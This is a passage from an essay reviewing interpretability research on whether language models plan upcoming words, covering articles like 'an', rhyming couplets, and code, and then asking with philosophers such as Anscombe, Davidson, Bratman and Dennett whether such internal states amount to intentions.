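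"An accountant" is different, because "an" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel sound. A representation of "accountant" at "is" therefore already helps the model predict the next token, "an", so it isn't a case of pre-caching.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and concrete objects, 105 of which call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of "an" descriptions for which the model writes "an". Each prompt starts with one completed example to show the model the format.

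All the Qwen-3 models tested had a recall above 0.8 for "a". When the correct article was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 0.8 at 14 billion.

A second task shows that the small models can fail even when they can work out the answer. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is 1", but small models usually write "are" and then the right number, which produces "there are 1 dog". The result of the subtraction doesn't affect their choice of verb.

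Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see where "an" comes from in the larger models. A transcoder is much like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's feed-forward networks from that network's input. Theirs had 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. At "is" in the accountant prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for accounting and for words that begin with "acc". These activate other features that make "an" more likely.

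For the causal tests, a feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at "is" and meets one of two conditions. Either it raises the score of the planned word or its beginning, or the word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. Hanna and Ameisen then made two changes:

- On items that a model had answered correctly, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only on "an" items.
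- On items that a model had got wrong, they multiplied its planning features by five. The probability of the correct article rose sharply on "an" items, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and hardly changed on "a" items.

The difference between the articles makes sense if models write "a" by default and need information about the noun only to write "an". The smaller models also seem to have the mechanism but not activate it reliably. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fail on an item that requires "an", far fewer planning features are active than when they succeed.

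The improvement on "an" items depends on which features the researcher amplifies. To test whether any disturbance at "is" would shift a model away from its default, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features among those active at that position. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help.

### A direct link from the noun to the article

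A feature for "accountant" might make "an" more likely without any process that matches the article to the noun. Each feature adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, and the output step compares that state with a vector for every token. If the "accountant" feature's vector happened to resemble the output vector for "an", the feature would raise the score of "an" directly.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Under this restriction, setting the planning features to zero did much less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, and those that promote "an" are the obvious candidates.

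Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, just as a network can learn "New York" as a string. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same interventions work for "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. The reply is reasonable, though "there is 1" is also a common string.

The ablation and amplification tests measure only the article, so they don't show whether the features also help produce the noun. Once a model has written "an", it can work out "accountant" again from the description. Some evidence that the features do produce the noun comes from another experiment, in which Hanna and Ameisen amplified them while models wrote unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. So the features can produce the noun by themselves, but they affect the article mainly in sentences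 that already call for one.

The ability is also uneven across languages. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" must match the noun's gender, recall for "la" never exceeded 0.6, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to change. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "three loaves of bread". In tests on ten Chinese sentences, replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

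### "Rabbit" at the line break

In all of these tasks the planned word comes almost immediately. The best-known evidence for planning over a longer stretch comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

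Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, combining the meaning of the line with the required sound only when it reached the last word. They looked for the causes of "rabbit" with a larger kind of transcoder, with 30 million features across all layers. Important causes were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

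When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". In the original run, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and here the planned word affected the choice of a word several positions before it.

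Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at each token position in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Across a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the added word in 70% of cases, though one of the listed "rabbit" successes ends in "hare". In some of the published successes, the line clearly leads up to the word, as when the pages of books "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In others it hardly does. For example, a couplet about a bot named Claude ends "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted as well.

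The 70% measures what the model does with a word that a researcher has added, not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the relevant features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. They chose their cases because the method worked on them, and offer them as existence proofs. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments because the model is closed, so the next studies used open models.

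### Patching the line break in open models

Ma and Rui asked whether open models store the rhyme at the line break and whether they use it from there. On ordinary text from the Pile, their probes do no better than word frequencies by eight tokens ahead (k = 8). The rhyming word in their couplets also comes eight tokens after the line break on average, so if a probe at the line break can predict it, something about the couplet must make it easier to predict than a typical word at that distance.

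A probe can find the upcoming rhyme in Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest models tested from each of the three families. In these models, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage.

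The comparison with ordinary text leaves open a simpler explanation, that the rhyme makes the couplet's last word easier to guess. If the first line ends in "fright", anyone who knows the task can guess "night" or "light" from that word, while most passages in the Pile give no such clue about the eighth word ahead. A text-only predictor given "fright" would be a stricter baseline. Ma and Rui used patching to test whether the line-break state has any effect.

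Their design resembles the Superdome swap. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear", and both second lines start with "and hoped that". Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the "fear" run, and checked whether the completed line rhymed with "fear". One patched run ended "and hoped that someone would appear". Because both second lines start the same way, their opening words can't explain the change in rhyme.

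The experiment used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair at each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break began to work at the same depth, and its success rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90.

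Ma and Rui also replaced the states at one position in every layer at once. These are the shares of completions that took the other prompt's rhyme:

| Model | Last word of line one | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other ten models Ma and Rui tested, replacing the line-break states redirected between 0% and 7% of completions, so Gemma-3-27B is the only one of the 14 in which the line break has a substantial effect. To check whether any disruption would change the rhyme, they replaced the last word's state in two of the models with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. Both replacements produced the other rhyme rarely or not at all.

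Ma and Rui traced the exception to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma-3-27B. Each attention layer has several heads, which read earlier positions in different ways, and these five carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed the last word's state, recorded the five heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole line-break state. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

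### How the other models still rhyme

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B can rhyme without using the line break because "fright" is still in the prompt, and any later position can attend to it.

Hanna and Ameisen observed how Qwen-3 models rhyme the second line of a couplet with the first. The rhyme has little influence on much of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that are normally active a few tokens before a line ends become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which carries forward its sound, such as "-ayed" from "stayed". Features for that sound then become active in the second line and lead the model to a word such as "laid".

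The timing of the rhyme depends on these features. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified them near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the same models rhymed under 20% of the couplets, all of which they had originally rhymed.

The probe results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are thus a good example of a common cause. The cause here is "fright", just as it may be "Madison Square Garden" in the case of "York".

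In the patching runs, the line break points to one rhyme and the unchanged last word to another, and the models produce the rhyme that fits the last word. They might still use the line-break state if attention to the last word were blocked. A second experiment that blocked that attention would show whether the state is a backup or has no influence.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested a wider range of open models, 23 in total, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted rhymes into ten families, such as "-ick", "-ain" and "-ight", and generated 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ick" to "-ain", they used the same kind of direction as Cox and colleagues. They took the model's average hidden state at one position over 85 "-ain" lines and subtracted its average at that position over 85 "-ick" lines. They multiplied this difference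 by 1.5, which makes the effect more consistent, and added it to the hidden state at the same position, in one layer, while the model processed a new line ending in "-ick".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui also repeated their own experiment with steering instead of patching and got the same result. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma 3 27B, but had no noticeable effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

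The two papers agree on these facts but describe them differently. Maar and colleagues count successful steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning, and conclude that all 23 models plan this way. Ma and Rui say that most models "condition on" the rhyme word throughout. Their wording seems safer for this result, because steering at that word would also work on a model that improvises, matching the first line's sound only when it reaches the end of the second line. If a researcher altered the state at "brick" to resemble words in "-ain", such a model would rhyme with "-ain" without having planned anything. Steering at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from an earlier word.

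Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read both the last word and the line break. In four couplets they examined, changing only these heads' output reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token's score.

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

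Changing the rhyme shows at most forward planning. To show backward planning, the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and the model continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The earlier words in the new line seem to lead up to "light", but a single example could be luck.

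To measure this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. For example, they checked whether a model given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" would write a word ending in "-ight". All 23 models restored the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other families appeared. Steered lines did about as well as ordinary ones, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

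Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative result with Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for the rhyme sound of another couplet. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the new lines ended in an exact rhyme with the other couplet. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed around 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, and steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines the model rewrote with random sampling alone.

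Hanna and Ameisen then cut the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. It produced the rhyme equally often after both. Steering had changed the line without making it lead better to the new rhyme, and they conclude that these models plan couplets forward but not, to any great extent, backward.

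Both studies include Qwen3 models, so a difference between models can't fully explain their different results. The tests also measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, which pushes the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever the second line says. This could hide a modest contribution from the second line itself. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line can guide the model, and their test should detect weaker preparation.

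It may also pick up things other than preparation. First lines that end in "king" are often about royalty, and a second line about royalty will tend to end in "ring" or "king" even if the model never considered the rhyme. The steered lines partly guard against this, because their first lines belong to a different rhyme family. However, the steering vector is the difference between the averages for two sets of lines, so it will include any difference in their subject matter as well as in their sound.

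Preparation could also begin very late. Near the end of the line, a Qwen model might attend back to "-ight" and choose "golden" because "light" can follow. Maar and colleagues' test would correctly count this as backward planning, but the plan would have formed only a word or two before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in the larger models they tested. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word like "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified features of this kind in children's stories, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and followed it became one in which she "saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, though, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the words before it.

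Maar and colleagues also report backward planning in question answering. Steering at the question mark from an "eye" answer towards a "heart" answer made "an" rarer and "a" more common. The shift appeared in all 23 models, even though Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an" when they should have. These results are compatible, because steering can shift a model's choice of article even if the model often chooses badly unaided. But the steering vector comes from questions whose answers differ in both noun and article, so it could contain a signal for "a" as well as one for "heart". That signal could change the article without any influence from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's feature experiments are more convincing here, because they start from features for the noun and test how those features affect the article.

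### Planning and improvising in a small model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which continues it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, and the paper tests whether the model had planned the rhyme.

The paper uses sparse autoencoders to break the model's computation into features, and it treats a feature as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria. First, the feature must promote the later word when passed through the model's output step. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one word between that position and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. If a feature promotes the later word but has a causal effect only at the position just before that word, the paper classifies it as improvisation.

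No group of features met both criteria for any word of Gemma's line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion (from "had to grab") combined to select the word. Lindsey and colleagues had first expected to find roughly this process in Claude.

The same small model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it must sort a list of pairs by their second elements. When it is about to write a comma after the list's name, features for "1" are already active, and the finished code uses a "1" to select the second element. Suppressing these features makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appears and the code fails its test.

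Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, the paper classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The base version, which had no instruction tuning, solved 7 of the 13 planning tasks and all 11 improvisation tasks. If its six failures had been distributed at random among these 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1% of the time. The base model often planned too, but towards a wrong token, so the paper suggests that instruction tuning improves planning that is already there. Another possible explanation for the failures is that the planning tasks are harder.

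The causal criterion is weaker than it looks, because an intervention that changes the next token can send a program on a different course, and a particular later token may be missing for that reason alone. In another task, suppressing features for "2" makes the model switch from a closed formula to a recursive function. This is consistent with a plan to write "2", but almost any intervention that triggered the switch would have removed the "2". The paper excludes runs that degenerate into nonsense, which helps. Suppressing random features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would show how often the token disappears by chance from programs that still make sense.

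### Different models, different tests

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B give opposite results on the same first line, but the studies used different methods as well as different models. The transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, while the autoencoders for Gemma have about 16,000 in each of 26 layers, or about 400,000 in total. A plan in Gemma could therefore go unnoticed if no feature corresponds to it. This is less likely for "habit" than for most words, because the search found features for "habit" and they had no effect until the end. The simplest explanation is that the two models produce the rhyme in different ways.

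Results for the line break are consistent across studies. Claude, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B carry rhyme information through it, while two research groups independently found little or no such effect in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. According to Hanna and Ameisen, attention in Qwen3 returns to the end of the first line when the rhyme is due, which explains why the effect is weak or absent there.

Studies agree less about how far a line prepares for its rhyme. The clearest examples come from Claude, but Lindsey and colleagues selected cases that their method could explain. In the two Gemma models that can be steered at either the line break or the last word, Maar and colleagues found that the resulting lines lead up to their rhymes about equally well in both cases. The position from which a model reads the rhyme may therefore have little to do with how early it starts to write towards it.

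An extension of Maar and colleagues' test could measure directly how far ahead the preparation begins. A researcher could remove the first line as before, but cut the second line back one word at a time instead of removing only its last word. If "Soaring above bathed" already made an "-ight" ending more likely than the original line's opening did, the preparation would have begun several words ahead. If the advantage appeared only after "golden", the model would have been planning one word at a time.

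## From a future word's causal role to an intention

When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line. A state at the line break therefore helps determine how the line ends. This doesn't establish that Claude intended to write "rabbit", because a state can cause behavior without being an intention. Someone with pepper in their nose is going to sneeze, and something inside them is causing it, but they don't intend to sneeze. To call the state an intention, one would have to show that it represents the word, and that the representation plays the role in the model that an intention plays in a person. Philosophers disagree about what each of these requires, so an experiment that matters on one account can be irrelevant on another.

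### When a state represents a word

Machine-learning papers often call any hidden state a "representation". The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. She proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information:* the states carry information about the property.
- *Use:* the network uses that information to perform its task.
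- *Misrepresentation:* a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In one of her examples, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation could only be true if some of BERT's states represent parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that a network's state carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the state's information about the property and leaves the rest of the state alone. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so she uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention has to make every successful and plausible probe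 less certain, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 and "verb" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the intervention makes both equally likely, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Harding provisionally counts a probe as plausible if it is linear and no larger than it needs to be.

These criteria fit parts of speech better than they fit "rabbit". Harding's test for use checks whether performance gets worse when the information is removed. But when Claude's "rabbit" features were removed, it ended the line with "a powerful habit", which rhymes with "grab it" just as well. Taken literally, the test would imply that Claude hadn't used the information, even though removing it changed the line. For planned words, it would make more sense to test whether the output changes than whether it gets worse.

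Misrepresentation is a bigger problem. Grammar makes "waltzes" a noun in that sentence whatever BERT's states are, but the last word of Claude's line depends partly on the model's state at the line break. If a researcher adds a feature for "green" to that state and the line then ends in "green", the altered state is correct. If the "rabbit" features are active but the model writes "habit", the state could be a false prediction or an abandoned plan.

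Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation needn't mention error. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes, but for a model's representations to count as beliefs, it also requires them to be coherent with one another and work the same way across different subjects. These requirements matter for "rabbit" because most accounts of intention involve beliefs, such as a belief that "rabbit" would complete the rhyme.

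Probes matter most on the view that representing something is a way of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes to this view but notes a problem with the philosopher Fred Dretske's version. For Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so no state could represent something falsely. Looser notions of information might avoid this problem.

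Harding limits her claims to parts of a system and what they represent, whereas an intention belongs to the whole agent. A person's visual system can represent edges without the person having opinions about those edges. So even if the "rabbit" features met all three criteria, what Claude intends would still be an open question.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have used classifiers to decode brain scans since the early 2000s, and many took successful decoding as evidence of what the brain represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. The reasoning, as they reconstruct it, is that groups of neurons encode information in patterns of activity, which other neurons read by something like a weighted sum. A linear classifier also computes weighted sums, so the brain can supposedly read whatever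 the classifier can.

They reject the last step. A linear classifier will use any combination of signals that separates the conditions, even one the brain doesn't use. In one study they cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. A classifier can also miss information that a region represents. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons show that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier couldn't identify the face from scans of the same regions.

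Even if a decoded signal predicts behaviour, it may only correlate with the signal that the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues would give more weight to a psychological model that predicts detailed behaviour from the structure of brain activity. In two experiments, for example, people categorised objects faster when their brain activity lay further from a classifier's boundary between categories, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts.

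Part of the critique doesn't carry over to language models. The smallest unit of a typical scan is over 2 millimetres wide, coarser than the columns of neurons that encode orientation, whereas a probe receives the same numbers as the next layer. Researchers can also change those numbers. But a linear probe on thousands of numbers, like one on a brain scan, will use any information that helps it predict, and decoding "rabbit" from the line break doesn't show that the next layer extracts it in the same way.

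### Choices decoded before people report them

In the best-known attempt to decode an intention, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) scanned people while they watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed one of two buttons, with their left or right index finger. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided, and in 88.6% of cases this put the decision within a second of the press. The analysis covered 12 people, chosen partly because they pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to.

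A classifier could use activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, to predict the button 7 seconds before the decision. Scanners measure blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so the paper puts the true lead at up to 10 seconds. The graphs for the early regions run only from 50%, the accuracy of guessing, to 60%, though the paper describes the accuracy as high. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up with a more powerful scanner, reached at most 57% just before the decision. Its earliest successful decoding came about 7.5 seconds ahead.

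Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, trained a linear classifier on people's responses in earlier trials, without any brain data, and it predicted their next choice about as accurately as the brain scans did. People are bad at choosing randomly, so their past choices partly predict the next one. This classifier is the equivalent of a text-only baseline for a language model.

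The result suggested that the scans might contain only a trace of the previous choice. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested this directly. In their data, the previous choice predicted the next with 62–64% accuracy. Because this link is weak, a mere trace would have to be very easy to read. If the classifier recovered the previous choice with accuracy $a$, its accuracy on the next one would be roughly

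$$0.63\,a + 0.37\,(1 - a)$$

To reach 57%, $a$ would have to be about 77%. But when the researchers trained the classifier on the previous choice instead of the upcoming one, they found no decodable information.

The reanalysis is good evidence against a leftover trace. It doesn't show that the scans add any information beyond the past choices. Testing that would require comparing a classifier given only the past choices with one given both the choices and the scans. The frontopolar signal could reflect a preference that those choices helped to form.

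The way researchers align trials can also produce a misleading result. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated random decisions between two equivalent options, in trials that held no information about the coming choice. They aligned the trials on the final event, as brain studies do, and a standard classifier scored above chance long before it. The same could happen to a probe if a researcher aligned couplets on their rhyming word and counted backwards. Probes at the line break avoid this particular problem because anyone can identify the line break before the rhyme arrives.

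Suppose the signal is real and influences the choice. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues in *Effective Intentions* (2009) and later work that such activity need not be an intention or a decision. It may be an urge, or a slight bias towards one button, that makes an intention more likely without settling the choice. In the same way, someone can lean towards the cheese in the fridge and then take the yoghurt.

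An accuracy of 60% fits Mele's reading but doesn't prove it, because a noisy scan of a firm decision could produce the same figure. Results from the motor cortex also give his reading some support. Soon and colleagues found no information there about the chosen hand until around the time of the press, and they use this to argue that people hadn't consciously decided early and then waited. But an unconscious decision to press the left button would presumably also start to prepare the left hand. Soon and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the frontopolar cortex may be where the brain makes the actual decision, and a table in their supplement lists areas "encoding intention". They were more careful in a press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, where they said they did not yet know where the final decision happens or whether a person can still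 reverse a choice that these areas have prepared.

With a language model, it is much easier to tell a bias from a noisy reading, because a researcher can restart the model from exactly the same states a hundred times. If the line ends in "rabbit" 60 times and in "habit" 40 times, the states themselves were biased toward "rabbit", and the uncertainty did not come from a noisy reading. What would make such a bias an intention depends on the account of intention.

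### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe holds that people know their intentional actions without observation. Someone stirring a sauce, for example, can say that they are stirring it without looking at their hand. If they discover that they have also been tapping their foot, they were not tapping it intentionally.

A probe gives its user an observer's knowledge of what the model will write. Anscombe illustrates how this differs from an intention with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man buys margarine when he has butter on his list, his mistake is in the shopping, whereas a detective who records that purchase as butter has made a mistake in the list. A probe's output is like the detective's list, except that it is produced before the model writes the word. If the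 probe predicts "rabbit" and the model writes "habit", we treat the prediction as the error.

The state that the probe reads could resemble either list. Which one it resembles matters to the puzzle about misrepresentation, because an intention that a person fails to carry out isn't a false belief about the future. A researcher could test this by waiting until the "rabbit" features are active and then inserting words that make "rabbit" awkward, so that the line begins "His hunger was a rather". If the features fade and the line ends in whatever now fits best, the state was acting like a forecast. If the model steers the rest of the line back to "rabbit", the state was acting more like the shopping list.

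On this account, the question is what the model knows about its own writing, so probing is only indirectly relevant. One test would be to ask the model, before it writes the line, which word the line will end on, then replace "rabbit" with "green" in its states and ask again. If the answer and the line both changed to "green", they would have a common source, and the model would not be guessing its ending from the prompt as an outsider might. A critic could still say that the model had merely observed one of its own states.

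Models' poor estimates of the length of their own answers are weaker evidence against their having intentions than they seem. People who set out to explain something seldom know how many words it will take. Anscombe requires only that they know what they are doing under the description they have in mind, and that description doesn't usually include a word count.

Donald Davidson gives a counterexample to Anscombe's requirement in *Intending* (1978). A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the bottom copy will be legible, so he doesn't know that he is making ten, but if he succeeds, he has done it intentionally. A defender of Anscombe can answer that the man knows without looking that he is trying to make ten copies. The requirement could also be too strict for models. A model might have an intention that it can't report, and Anscombe herself allowed that a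 cat stalking a bird has intentions.

### Davidson's nervous climber

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson argues that a person acts for a reason when a desire or other favourable attitude, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action. For example, I open the window because I want fresh air and believe that opening it will let some in. Interventions are therefore directly relevant, since they test whether a state causes what the model does, whereas a probe helps mainly by finding a state to intervene on.

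Causation alone isn't enough to make an action intentional, as Davidson recognised. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. The attitudes must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

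Steering experiments can go wrong in a similar way. A strong enough push towards "rabbit" may force the model to output the word whether or not it rhymes or makes sense. This would show that the direction can cause the word, but the model would not have produced it for anything like a reason. Researchers would also want to avoid the idle directions that Makelov and colleagues found, which change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

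In the rabbit case, Davidson's account requires something like a wish to rhyme and a belief that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". The features for the sound of "grab it" do activate those for "rabbit", but that could be a step from an aim to a means or just an association between sounds. One could try to distinguish these by asking for a second line that must *not* rhyme. An association would still tend to activate "rabbit", while a model choosing words for a reason would have reason to avoid it. A more thorough test would keep the instruction the same and change only the internal state that encodes it, to see whether the choice of word changes accordingly.

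Even a clear result would not settle whether the model has beliefs and desires if Davidson was right that these come only in large, mostly rational networks. On his view, to believe that a word rhymes, one must also believe many other things about words and sounds. No single feature could then be a belief, and evidence of beliefs would have to come from the model's behaviour across many tasks.

### Bratman's commitments

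Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), objects to reducing intentions to desires and beliefs. Someone can want both to go to a concert and to spend the evening at home, but intending to go to the concert settles the matter. The intention persists unless something gives them reason to reconsider. It rules out incompatible plans, such as inviting friends round that evening, and leads them to think about means, such as buying a ticket. Bratman thinks creatures with limited time need intentions because they can't weigh everything again at every moment.

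This account is probably the most useful to experimenters, because each part of the role suggests a measurement. Backward planning corresponds to the search for means. In Claude's line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and in Qwen-3 the "accountant" features made "an" more likely. A probe can track whether a candidate persists and whether its rivals fade, and interventions can show whether the surviving candidate is responsible.

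At the line break, though, Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit". On Bratman's account, this looks more like considering two options than intending one. He gives a fairly similar example, in which an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. If he hits one, he has hit it intentionally. Yet he can't have intended to hit each target, because those intentions would conflict, and he had no more reason to intend one than the other. Similarly, a model could be guided by two possible endings without being committed to either. A researcher could follow the features for both words through the line and find the token, if there is one, after which adding "habit" no longer changes the ending.

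A model can appear to persist with a word without having committed to it. If it worked out the best rhyme afresh at every token, it would keep arriving at "rabbit", since "grab it" stays in the prompt. It would be like someone who wants to go to a concert whenever they think about it but hasn't planned to go. To test for commitment, a researcher could let the model process the line break and then block attention to the first line from every later position. If the line still ended in "rabbit", the model must have used a stored choice. Most of the open models whose line-break states Ma and Rui swapped would probably fail this test, because they read the rhyme from the first line. Gemma-3-27B might pass for the rhyme sound, but that wouldn't show commitment to a particular word.

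A commitment should survive small disturbances but give way to good reasons. Someone committed to going to a concert would still go in a drizzle, but should drop the plan if the singer cancels. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, probes could read the model's yes-or-no answers early, but misleading reasoning often overturned those answers. Whether this counts against a commitment depends on whether that reasoning gave the model a good reason to change its answer.

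The main objection is that Bratman's account describes plans people make ahead of time, while much of what people do intentionally, such as catching a falling cup, involves no settled plan. A model writes a couplet in a few dozen tokens, and it could be a mistake to expect the kind of planning a person uses to organise a week. A model could fail all of these tests and still do something intentionally in a weaker sense.

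### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett gives the inner workings much less weight. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he proposes that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if treating it as a rational agent with those attitudes predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

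In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to anyone playing against the program, but the program contained no rule or stored sentence that said so. The tendency came from everything else it did. A probe trained to find the thought might therefore find nothing, and on Dennett's view this wouldn't make the description wrong.

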